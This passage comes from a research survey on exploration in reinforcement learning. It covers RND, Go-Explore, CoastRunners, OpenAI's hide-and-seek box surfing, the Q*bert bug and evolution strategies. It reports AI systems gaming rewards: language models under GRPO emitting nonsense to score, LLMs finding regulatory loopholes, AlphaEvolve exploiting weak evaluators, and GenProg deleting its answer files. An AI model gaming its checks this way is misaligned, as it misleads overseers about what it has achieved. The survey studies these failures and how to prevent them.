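Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a prediction error instead of a count. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent visits. The error is larger on new screens than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. Burda and colleagues combined RND with PPO. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports average RND scores of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, 1,859 on Venture and −3 on Pitfall!.

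Some of this progress may have come from other changes. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the RND result used 1.97 billion frames, while the pseudo-count result used 100 million. They attached several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and gave each 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy exploration. But on the other six games in the hardest class, the bonuses did not differ visibly from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. Neither tuning the bonuses on other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall results.

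That comparison is slightly unfair to RND. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques that were critical to RND's original score. Rainbow also isn't a policy-gradient method, so the result may not carry over fully to PPO. Still, *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) found the same pattern. RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge and poorly in Habitat, a set of simulated indoor spaces, while a bonus that measures novelty only within the current episode did the opposite. The kind of novelty that is useful seems to depend on the game, so a good score on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence that a bonus will help in other games.

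A novelty bonus is also a proxy reward that an agent can exploit. In the standard "noisy TV" example, an agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar images finds a television showing random static and can collect the bonus forever by watching, because every image is new. Mhammedi and Cohan note that RND can still treat random observations as persistently novel. An ordinary loop is less of a problem because the bonus falls each time the agent revisits the same screens.

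### Starting nearer the reward

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by starting each training episode from a saved point in a single recorded demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. They made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. At first the agent started near the end, where it needed only a few correct actions to score. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and they repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning.

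On the cliff walk, an agent that starts one step from the end has an even chance of finding the reward. After learning that step, it starts two steps from the end, so it has only one new choice to discover at each stage. Training time grows with the square of the walk's length, while ordinary training time grows exponentially. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) had already restarted games from points in human play, but it did not move the starting point backwards. Salimans and Chen found that moving it back gradually was vital.

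The agent was trained with ordinary PPO and rewarded for the game score, not for similarity to the demonstration. After about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play, it scored 74,500, slightly above the demonstration's 71,500. Its average fell to 10,000 with "sticky actions", a setting in which the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) also reports that some runs failed to converge and that the method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall!.

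Go-Explore, developed at Uber AI Labs (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), needs no demonstration. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that point and explores from there. On a 30-step cliff walk, a program that could save after every correct step and always resume from its latest save would need about 60 choices on average. A second phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward method to turn the best trajectories into a policy, so reinforcement learning begins only after the search has found the rewards.

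The 2021 version of Go-Explore averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,945 on Pitfall! without game-specific knowledge. Earlier results with some hand-supplied knowledge were much higher. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* describes an agent that crossed 40 rooms of Pitfall!, and Taïga and colleagues cite a score of 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge.

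The main objection is that the method relies on saved games. Irpan (2018) pointed out that the search needs either a fully deterministic game or the ability to restore arbitrary states, and that the second phase needs a simulator too. That rules out a physical robot, which can't return to the moment before it fell. It is a smaller problem for software, where saving and restoring a state often takes little compute.

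These scores have since been surpassed. Mhammedi and Cohan's method runs many copies of a game with random actions and regularly replaces the copies that have died with clones of the best survivor, the one with the highest score or, in a tie, the one on the least familiar screen. It measures unfamiliarity by RND's prediction error, but only to choose which copy to clone, and no policy trains on this error. The method then trains a policy with PPO, working backwards from the trajectories it found. With sticky actions, the trained policies averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge, 101,972 on Pitfall! and 6,436 on Venture.

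### Bugs beyond the first key

Better exploration also reaches parts of a game that its players were never meant to use, but the most repeated example is wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent learned to make a key reappear by waiting, a legitimate move that its demonstration didn't contain. OpenAI wrote in its notes for the demonstration code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, that the agent had learned "to exploit a flaw in the emulator". Salimans and Chen corrected this in their December 2018 paper. They hadn't known that the game returns the key after enough time has passed. Mhammedi and Cohan confirm this and add that waiting is sometimes necessary because certain levels require the key more than once.

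Mhammedi and Cohan found a real bug in Montezuma's Revenge. In the middle room of each level, a player carrying a key can jump left off a rope and hit the platform where a skull patrols. The player then loses the key and receives a reward. Since the key in the first room reappears, the player can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. An agent that has never picked up a key can't trigger the bug, so a policy stuck in the first room could not have learned it.

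A search that always clones the highest-scoring copy would have kept exploiting the bug, collecting the reward without ever leaving the level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that recognised the room and the jump and marked the copy as dead. When they tested the trained policies, they also discarded any game with 30 rewards of 1,000 points in a row, because a known exploit lets a player stay in a treasure room and collect that reward repeatedly.

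### The boat that didn't finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score, which researchers assumed would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movement to reach them just after they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

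The finished loop required good timing, and random steering would hardly ever have produced all of it, but training could build it in small steps. A boat that drifts into one target is rewarded at once, and a boat that turns back and hits a second target is rewarded again, so training can reinforce each step before the next appears. In the cliff-walk picture, this is a walk with a reward at every step. The layout of the rewards makes it very plausible that the loophole began close to random behaviour, but this is an inference, because OpenAI didn't publish how often an untrained boat hit the targets.

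Some Atari games have easy loopholes too. Bellemare and colleagues list eight, including Kung-Fu Master and Road Runner, where ε-greedy exploration is enough to find a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They put seven games in the class with Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI suggested that learning from human demonstrations could prevent the boat's behaviour, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. That would apply to an agent that imitates people, but Salimans and Chen's agent used a demonstration only for its starting points and was free to pursue any score it could find from there.

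DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the agent gains or loses the difference when it moves. Under such a scheme, a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing overall, ignoring any discount for delay. The CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap and took none away.

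The key was the intended goal of the first room, and the lagoon was a mistake in the scoring, but a policy gradient depends only on how often the policy samples a behaviour and how well that behaviour scores. If CoastRunners had given points only at the finishing line, an untrained boat might have scored nothing for a very long time. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge becomes easy when the agent earns rewards along the way. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), A3C consistently scored 0 on the game after more than 200 million frames. When the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching hand-picked locations, it consistently left the first room, with an average score of 400.

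## Physics exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments

In CoastRunners, the layout of the targets happened to reward each small step towards the loophole. Competing against an opponent can also reward such steps. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers began riding on boxes to look over the hiders' walls, which the designers hadn't known the simulator allowed. An untrained seeker would hardly ever have stumbled on this "box surfing". These seekers could find it because both teams had already learned several simpler tricks.

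### The game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a game with one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can push themselves in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside the play area gets −10. There is no reward for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

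The agents trained with PPO and self-play, in which the policy plays against itself as it learns, so each team's opponents improve along with it. The reward for a behaviour in hide-and-seek depends on what the other team has learned to do, whereas each behaviour in the toy models had a fixed reward.

### Six stages

| Stage | Team | New strategy | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | Early in training |
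| 2 | Hiders | Building forts from boxes and walls | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Using ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Box surfing | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking every box before building | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million. These timings are rough. When Baker and colleagues measured training speed separately, their default set-up took about 132 million episodes to reach stage 4.

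The researchers had expected the hiders to build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They suspected the agents had run out of new strategies after stage 4, because the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only useful tool. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers started bringing boxes to the locked ramps. A seeker would climb a ramp, step onto a box, grab it and ride it to the hiders' fort.

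In the simulator, a movement action applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and holding it, the force moves both of them. A person can't move a box this way, because walking forward requires pushing backwards against the floor. Someone standing on a box can push only against the box, so pulling it forward by hand doesn't move it along the floor.

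### Why surfing came so late

The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker that couldn't use ramps had almost no chance of getting onto a box. Seekers took about 100 million episodes to learn to use ramps. Even then, a seeker could carry a ramp straight to the fort, so it didn't need a box.

By locking the ramps away, the hiders stopped seekers from using them, but also increased the advantage of surfing. Suppose a seeker gets onto a box and sees a hider for 50 of the 144 scoring steps, for a total of −44. If seekers usually score that well with ramps, surfing has no advantage. If the ramps are locked away and seekers usually see nobody, their typical score is −144, so surfing has an advantage of 100 points.

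Learning one part of a sequence also makes the whole sequence far more common. Suppose surfing needs three events in the same episode, each with a chance of one in 1,000: the seeker climbs a ramp, steps onto an unlocked box, and grabs the box while pushing itself towards the hiders. An untrained seeker would do all three about once in a billion episodes. If training raised the chance of climbing to one half, the seeker would do all three about once in two million episodes. Over 270 million episodes, the untrained seeker would have a 24% chance of surfing at least once, while the trained one would surf about 135 times.

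The initial rate of accidental surfing is unknown, and so is the reason surfing took so long to become common. Accidental surfing may have been much rarer than one in two million, or it may have happened many times without spreading, because one successful ride has little influence on an update that averages over thousands of episodes.

### Evidence from starting positions

In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested part of this explanation in the same environment by isolating the ramp-use stage. They placed a stationary hider in a closed room and trained a single seeker to get in with a ramp. When episodes started from random positions, the seeker succeeded 15.3% of the time after 25 million steps. Another seeker began with the ramp next to the wall and itself next to the ramp, then moved on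 to harder starts as it improved. It succeeded 99.7% of the time after the same amount of training. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the runs with random starts varied widely (standard deviation of 16 percentage points).

That task had no learning opponent. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to a small version of the full game, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. They restarted 70% of episodes from situations the agents had already visited, favouring those where the estimated score was changing quickly or uncertain. At the ramp-use stage, most of these restarts placed the seeker close to the room's walls. The agents went through the first four stages with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed.

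Both experiments support the idea that ramp use was slow to appear because seekers were rarely in a position to discover it. Neither experiment included surfing. In the small version, the hiders block the door with the only box, so the seeker presumably has nothing to surf on.

Random layouts can provide some easy starts without anyone selecting them, because they sometimes put the right objects close together. A policy can learn a trick in an easy layout and then use it in harder ones. Baker and colleagues varied the arena from episode to episode, and when they reduced this randomisation, the agents reached fewer stages. One likely reason is that the agents had fewer easy starts. But variety may also have stopped them from relying on one memorised layout, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

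### Batch size and novelty

OpenAI considered large-scale training critical to progress through the stages. The default batch contained 64,000 short chunks of play. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more needed about the same number of episodes to reach ramp defence, but those with larger batches reached it in much less time. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 did not reach it within their allotted episodes.

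The small batches more likely hindered the amplification of the next strategy than its discovery. A million episodes offer the same number of chances to sample a rare behaviour whether training divides them into large or small batches, but an update based on fewer episodes is noisier and can more easily undo a recent gain. The small-batch runs may also have needed more episodes than they were given.

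OpenAI also trained agents with an exploration bonus for reaching rarely visited states, instead of a reward for hiding or seeking. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, and their interactions with objects became less meaningful as the state description became more detailed. Competition gave the hide-and-seek agents a reason to use objects in particular ways, such as putting a box in a doorway to block a seeker. The comparison doesn't show whether adding an exploration bonus to the ordinary game reward would have helped seekers discover surfing sooner.

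### How repeatable the results are

Baker and colleagues used three random seeds for their main results. Three runs can show that a sequence of strategies can occur more than once, but they are too few to estimate how often agents will learn surfing. If agents had only a 37% chance of learning it in each run, they would still learn it in all three runs about one time in twenty.

The timing is even less certain. If surfing had the same small chance of starting to spread in every episode, the waiting time would vary widely between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true average wait, based on three waits, would then run from less than half the observed average to nearly five times it.

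Later experiments have reproduced only the early stages. Chen, Xu and colleagues reached four of them in the small arena, but one of the team, Yi Wu, had also worked on the original study. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal worked independently of OpenAI. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), they reported running, chasing and fort building among agents that could fly. They left out ramps, which flying agents don't need, so their experiment couldn't test for surfing. They also rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, and made the arena harder in four phases. Without this gradual increase, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps.

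Kamal and colleagues reported that their hiders learned to build shelters in about 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI's figure is in episodes, and 25 million episodes of 240 steps each is 6 billion steps. The agents in the two experiments also had different abilities and rewards, so even a corrected ratio wouldn't mean much.

A full replication would now take much less computing time. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* describes a version of the hide-and-seek environment that runs more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating 380 million episodes would take about 13 hours, not counting the time to run and train the policy. Faster simulation makes rare exploits easier to study, and also more likely to appear in ordinary training runs.

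### Was surfing an exploit?

Surfing didn't break the rules of the game. The designers hadn't prohibited climbing on boxes, and the movement force worked as they had programmed it. The seekers also found hiders, as the reward was meant to encourage. If the true reward is simply success at hide-and-seek, surfing isn't reward hacking.

The researchers also wanted to know whether competition could produce physically realistic tool use, and by that standard surfing was a failure of the simulator. OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies. In a Twitter announcement reproduced by The Sociable, it said that the agents had used tools "to break our simulated physics". Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing was unexpected but exciting, while the paper's discussion lists it among "unwanted behaviors". The seekers are probably best described as having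 exploited the physics but not the score.

OpenAI found other tricks while building the environment. Packt Hub lists three besides surfing:

- Before the designers penalised agents for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.
- Hiders exploited the way the simulator handles contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area altogether.
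- Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air.

Running away with a box is closest to an exploit in the report's usual sense. The hider stays out of sight and collects its reward, but little of the intended game remains. The ramp tricks depended on how the simulator computes collisions, so a designer could have read every rule of the game without realizing the tricks were possible.

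### Competition as a correction

In CoastRunners, the targets in the lagoon kept giving points however often the boat hit them, but in self-play an exploit can earn less reward as it spreads. When seekers surf more often, hiders lose points, and any hider that happens to lock the nearby boxes scores better than usual. PPO then reinforces the locking, so the designers don't have to notice the exploit or change the reward.

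The hiders had already learned to lock boxes, but they took about 70 million episodes to learn to lock all of them as a defence against box surfing, compared with 10 million for the defence against ramps. A likely reason is that a seeker can ride a single unlocked box to the fort, so early attempts that locked only some of the boxes would often have earned no extra reward.

Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. They suggest that teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box during the preparation phase. Competition gave the hiders an incentive to stop the surfing, which worked against the exploit becoming entrenched, but it didn't return them to their earlier scores.

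The defence worked better in the smaller arena of Chen, Xu and colleagues. The hiders averaged about −20 points per episode when they could only run, 30 when they had a fort, 25 after the seeker learned to use the ramp, and 40 once they learned to move the ramp out of reach and lock it. The arena had only one ramp and one box, so the hiders could close off the seeker's routes completely.

An opponent also has no reason to counter an exploit unless the exploit lowers its own reward, and the counter may be an exploit too. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and competition rewarded them for it because seekers could no longer climb the ramps. Hiders that ran off with a box did lower the seekers' reward, but the designers dealt with that behaviour by adding the penalty for leaving the play area. The penalty was −10, ten times the size of the reward for a step of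 successful hiding.

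## Evolutionary search and the Q*bert bug

PPO trained the box-surfing seekers, but many of the best-known examples of programs exploiting bugs come from evolutionary search. These methods make random changes to a population of candidates, score them and build the next generation from the best. An evolution strategy applies this process to a neural network's weights. In 2018, one such strategy found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that was worth almost a million points. This raises the question of whether evolution finds bugs that policy gradients miss.

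### Noise in the weights

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested a method from the 1970s, which they call the canonical evolution strategy, on eight Atari games. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, which started at random values. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each copy.
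2. Let each copy play one whole episode and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Average the noise from those 50, giving more weight to higher ranks, and add the result to the original network.

Their weighting formula gives the top copy 8.2% of the average and the fiftieth 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that comes first with a million points has no more influence than one that comes first by a single point.

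An evolution strategy adds random noise to the policy's parameters once per episode and does not estimate which actions earned the score. A policy-gradient method instead samples actions at random and adjusts the probability of each one.

Adding noise to the weights can make some long sequences of actions much easier to find than choosing actions at random. Random actions complete the 30-step cliff walk about once in a billion attempts. But if the right choice is the same at every step, a single change to the weights can make a network choose it every time. If the right choices follow an arbitrary pattern, noise in the weights has no obvious advantage. In both cases, a behaviour that none of the 798 copies shows can't earn any reward in that round.

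Evolution strategies can also be gradient methods themselves. OpenAI published one in 2017, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that it estimates a gradient in the same way as REINFORCE. If θ is the current set of weights, ε is the random noise, σ is the size of the noise and F is the score for an episode, the update follows

E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ] / σ

In REINFORCE the random choice is an action, whereas here it is a whole set of weights. (In practice, OpenAI's method replaces F with the copy's rank. It also uses every copy, but the canonical method discards all but 50.) It is therefore more useful to distinguish these methods by whether the noise is in the weights or the actions than by whether they use evolution or gradients.

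### Two exploits in one game

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase it. In the first exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the board, and the enemy follows. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so the agent can keep repeating the cycle.

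In Chrabaszcz and colleagues' account, the agent found a loophole in the scoring, much like the lagoon in CoastRunners. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are co-authors of that paper too.

In the second exploit, the agent completes the first level and then jumps between platforms, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance, the platforms start to blink, and the agent's score climbs to nearly a million before the episode times out. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

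Each method had three training runs, and each final network played 30 evaluation games. The times below assume about 800 processors. Each cell lists the runs from best to worst.

| Method | Average scores after 1 hour | Average scores after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

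The network's scores averaged 263,242 over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 433,050, because it triggered the bug in only some of them. The 30 games differed only in how long the agent had to wait before its first move, and it scored low in 22 of them. If those 22 games averaged 10,000 points, the other eight averaged about 960,000.

### Would a policy gradient have missed the bug?

One of six runs found the blinking platforms, and it used the canonical evolution strategy. If both evolution strategies were equally likely to find the bug, a single successful run would use the canonical one half the time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't train an agent with a policy-gradient method under the same conditions, and several of their settings could have helped any method find these exploits.

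The agents trained on unclipped rewards. Atari researchers often limit each reward to between −1 and 1, which makes killing an enemy worth no more than any other scoring move. With the full score, the agents pursued the most valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Alien, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

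Their episodes also continued after the agent lost a life. An agent whose training episode ends at the first death has no reason to learn the jump off the board, because it never receives the points that come later. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploit episodes that continue after a death. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of Go-Explore whose policy learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The researchers then ended each episode at the first death, because the agent kept reaching the treasure room with no lives left, which triggered a bug that blocked the next level.

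The network always took the action with the highest output, so a copy that found a useful sequence could repeat it exactly. A policy that samples its actions would often break the sequence. If it chose the right action 95% of the time, it would complete a particular sequence of 100 actions in only 0.6% of its attempts. Exact repetition probably helped the network trigger the blinking platforms, if they depend on completing the level in a specific order, as Lehman and colleagues report. DQN can also play this way, since it takes its highest-valued action most of the time.

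The one-hour networks also trained on more frames, up to a billion, which is 25 times as many as PPO had in the comparison by Schulman and colleagues. The bug appeared only in the longer runs.

The canonical strategy wasn't good at exploring in general, either. In Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the submarine ran out of oxygen. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent held the middle of the road, accelerated and bounced off the cars in front. Both behaviours scored far above random play and needed no complex skills, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think that made them hard to escape. One run in Pong was still losing by an average of 9.8 points after five hours, while all three runs of OpenAI's strategy won 21–0.

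An evolution strategy found one hard-to-reach bug in Q*bert, once, under favourable settings. This does not show that evolution is especially good at finding bugs. Policy gradients have also found bugs, including several in OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulator.

### Closer comparisons

A fair test of an evolution strategy against a policy gradient would give both methods the same game, network, rewards and number of frames, and count the bugs each found over many runs. No published experiment appears to have done this. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) used a game that would suit such a test, a small maze with 25 artificial bugs at random positions, some of them inside walls or outside the maze.

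Studies of automated game testing show that evolution isn't necessary to find bugs. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), agents trained with DQN found artificial bugs that a random player rarely reached, partly because the random player soon lost the game. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) combined evolution with deep reinforcement learning and found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, but a hybrid can't show which method was responsible.

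The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a study of loopholes in laws and regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 were real regulations without the amendments that had later closed their loopholes. Another 20 had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those planted loopholes into fictional worlds. A language model, which was not asked to look for loopholes, proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the outcomes. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued.

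Researchers compared three methods, each with the same number of rollouts: a variant of GRPO, an evolutionary search that combined and mutated prompts while the model's weights stayed fixed, and a method that sampled everything in a single pass. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
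| GRPO variant | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Single pass of sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |

The policy gradient did better than evolution on real regulations, equally well on planted loopholes and worse on the fictional ones. Another language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled cases. The search evolved prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding noise to the weights would do better. But it doesn't support the idea that evolutionary methods are generally better at finding loopholes.

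Liu and colleagues also found that the policy gradient relied on varied sampling. When they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3 in three of the environments, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, the share of loopholes it found fell from 70% to 57%. This was the strongest training defence they tried, and a KL penalty made little difference.

### The digital-evolution anecdotes

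Much of evolution's reputation for finding bugs comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. They asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as "greatest hits". The cases are real and come from the people who ran the experiments. But the collection leaves out runs in which nothing surprising happened, and Lehman and colleagues didn't ask for stories about policy gradients, so the collection can't show how often evolution finds exploits or whether other methods find fewer.

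The anecdotes are more useful as evidence about what makes an exploit easy to find. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier by adjusting the pressure on a braking cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. Presumably any large enough force could trigger the error, which would explain why the search found it so early.

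A tic-tac-toe program was able to exploit its opponents because of how its designers had encoded its moves. It played five-in-a-row on an infinite board, and its output units could produce extremely large coordinates. When it moved very far away, opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A program limited to squares near the existing pieces would never have sampled that move.

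In GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, the benefit of an exploit spread to programs that hadn't copied it. One experiment scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When all candidates have the same score, selection can't favor one over another, just as GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of equal rewards.

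### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied an evolution strategy to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per round. Each copy always chose its most likely next token, so all the variation came from the weights. They concluded that the method was less prone to reward hacking than GRPO, nearly the opposite of the claim about Atari bugs.

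The evidence comes from training a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. For "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL coefficient β was 0 or 0.01, but not when it was 0.0167 or higher. Models trained with the evolution strategy produced none, even without a KL penalty, and their rewards were about as high.

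Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that GRPO samples at every token, which gives it many chances to find a single rewarding symbol. For example, if a nonsense symbol has a probability of 0.1%, GRPO will soon sample it, but a noisy copy of the model that always picks its most likely token won't produce it unless the noise makes that symbol the most likely. Noise in the weights could explain both reputations, because it makes a consistent long sequence easier to find and an isolated rare token harder to find.

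Their second reason is that an evolution strategy optimises the average score of noisy copies of a solution, so it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. A hack that works only at one precise setting would have a low average score. But some exploits work across many settings. Lehman and colleagues describe wheeled robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning, although the researchers had expected them to steer towards it. Spinning worked across an extremely large range of settings, while steering needed a delicate balance. Averaging would presumably favour an exploit like this.

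The conciseness result comes from four runs per setting on one model and one task, and a small KL penalty removed the difference. It is weaker evidence for the safety of evolution strategies than for the idea that where a method adds noise affects which exploits it finds.

The performance gap that Qiu and colleagues reported between evolution and GRPO has already shrunk. On Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.3% accuracy with evolution and 14.8% in the best GRPO run. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO on the same model and task. GRPO was ahead in seven of that paper's eight comparisons. The two studies' results may differ because of the GRPO software, the settings or the way they measured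 accuracy.

Abdi and colleagues found a side effect of evolution strategies that the training reward doesn't measure, though they didn't test for reward hacking. As they kept training a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell about 10% from its best level, and the decline continued even after Countdown scores had stopped improving. GRPO caused no comparable decline. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO had.

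Newer methods combine the two approaches. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) takes one answer from each of several noisy copies of a model, scores the answers by majority vote, and trains a separate model on them using GRPO-style advantages. New behaviors come from noise in the weights, and gradient updates then reinforce the ones that score well.

### Evolving programs instead of weights

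AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the highest-scoring versions start the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

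They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator checked only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. If a function has to be positive and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. Another cause was that the evaluator relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

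An exploit can take over this kind of search much faster than it can take over a policy. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of proposals, and if an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 proposals on average, 3,000 have a 95% chance of including it. If the exploit gets the top score, the search can save it and build on it immediately, without the slow growth from 0.1% to 0.2% that delays a plain policy gradient. The exploit is also easier to remove, because the search doesn't change the language model's weights. Researchers can repair the evaluator, rescore the saved programs and discard the ones that fail.

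Much of the work therefore goes into the evaluator. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project on singularities, the mathematician spent the most time adjusting the scoring until it matched the mathematical goal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The usual routine included a small trial run, then an investigation of why results on held-out measures lagged behind results on the ones AlphaEvolve was optimising.

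A separate final check can catch exploits that the search's own score misses. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converted the final solution to exact fractions and verified the result again, so that rounding errors couldn't produce a false record. Such a check would also have caught the exploit in Feldt's aircraft brakes, whose perfect score depended on a number too large for the simulator.

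### Fuzzing a verifier before training

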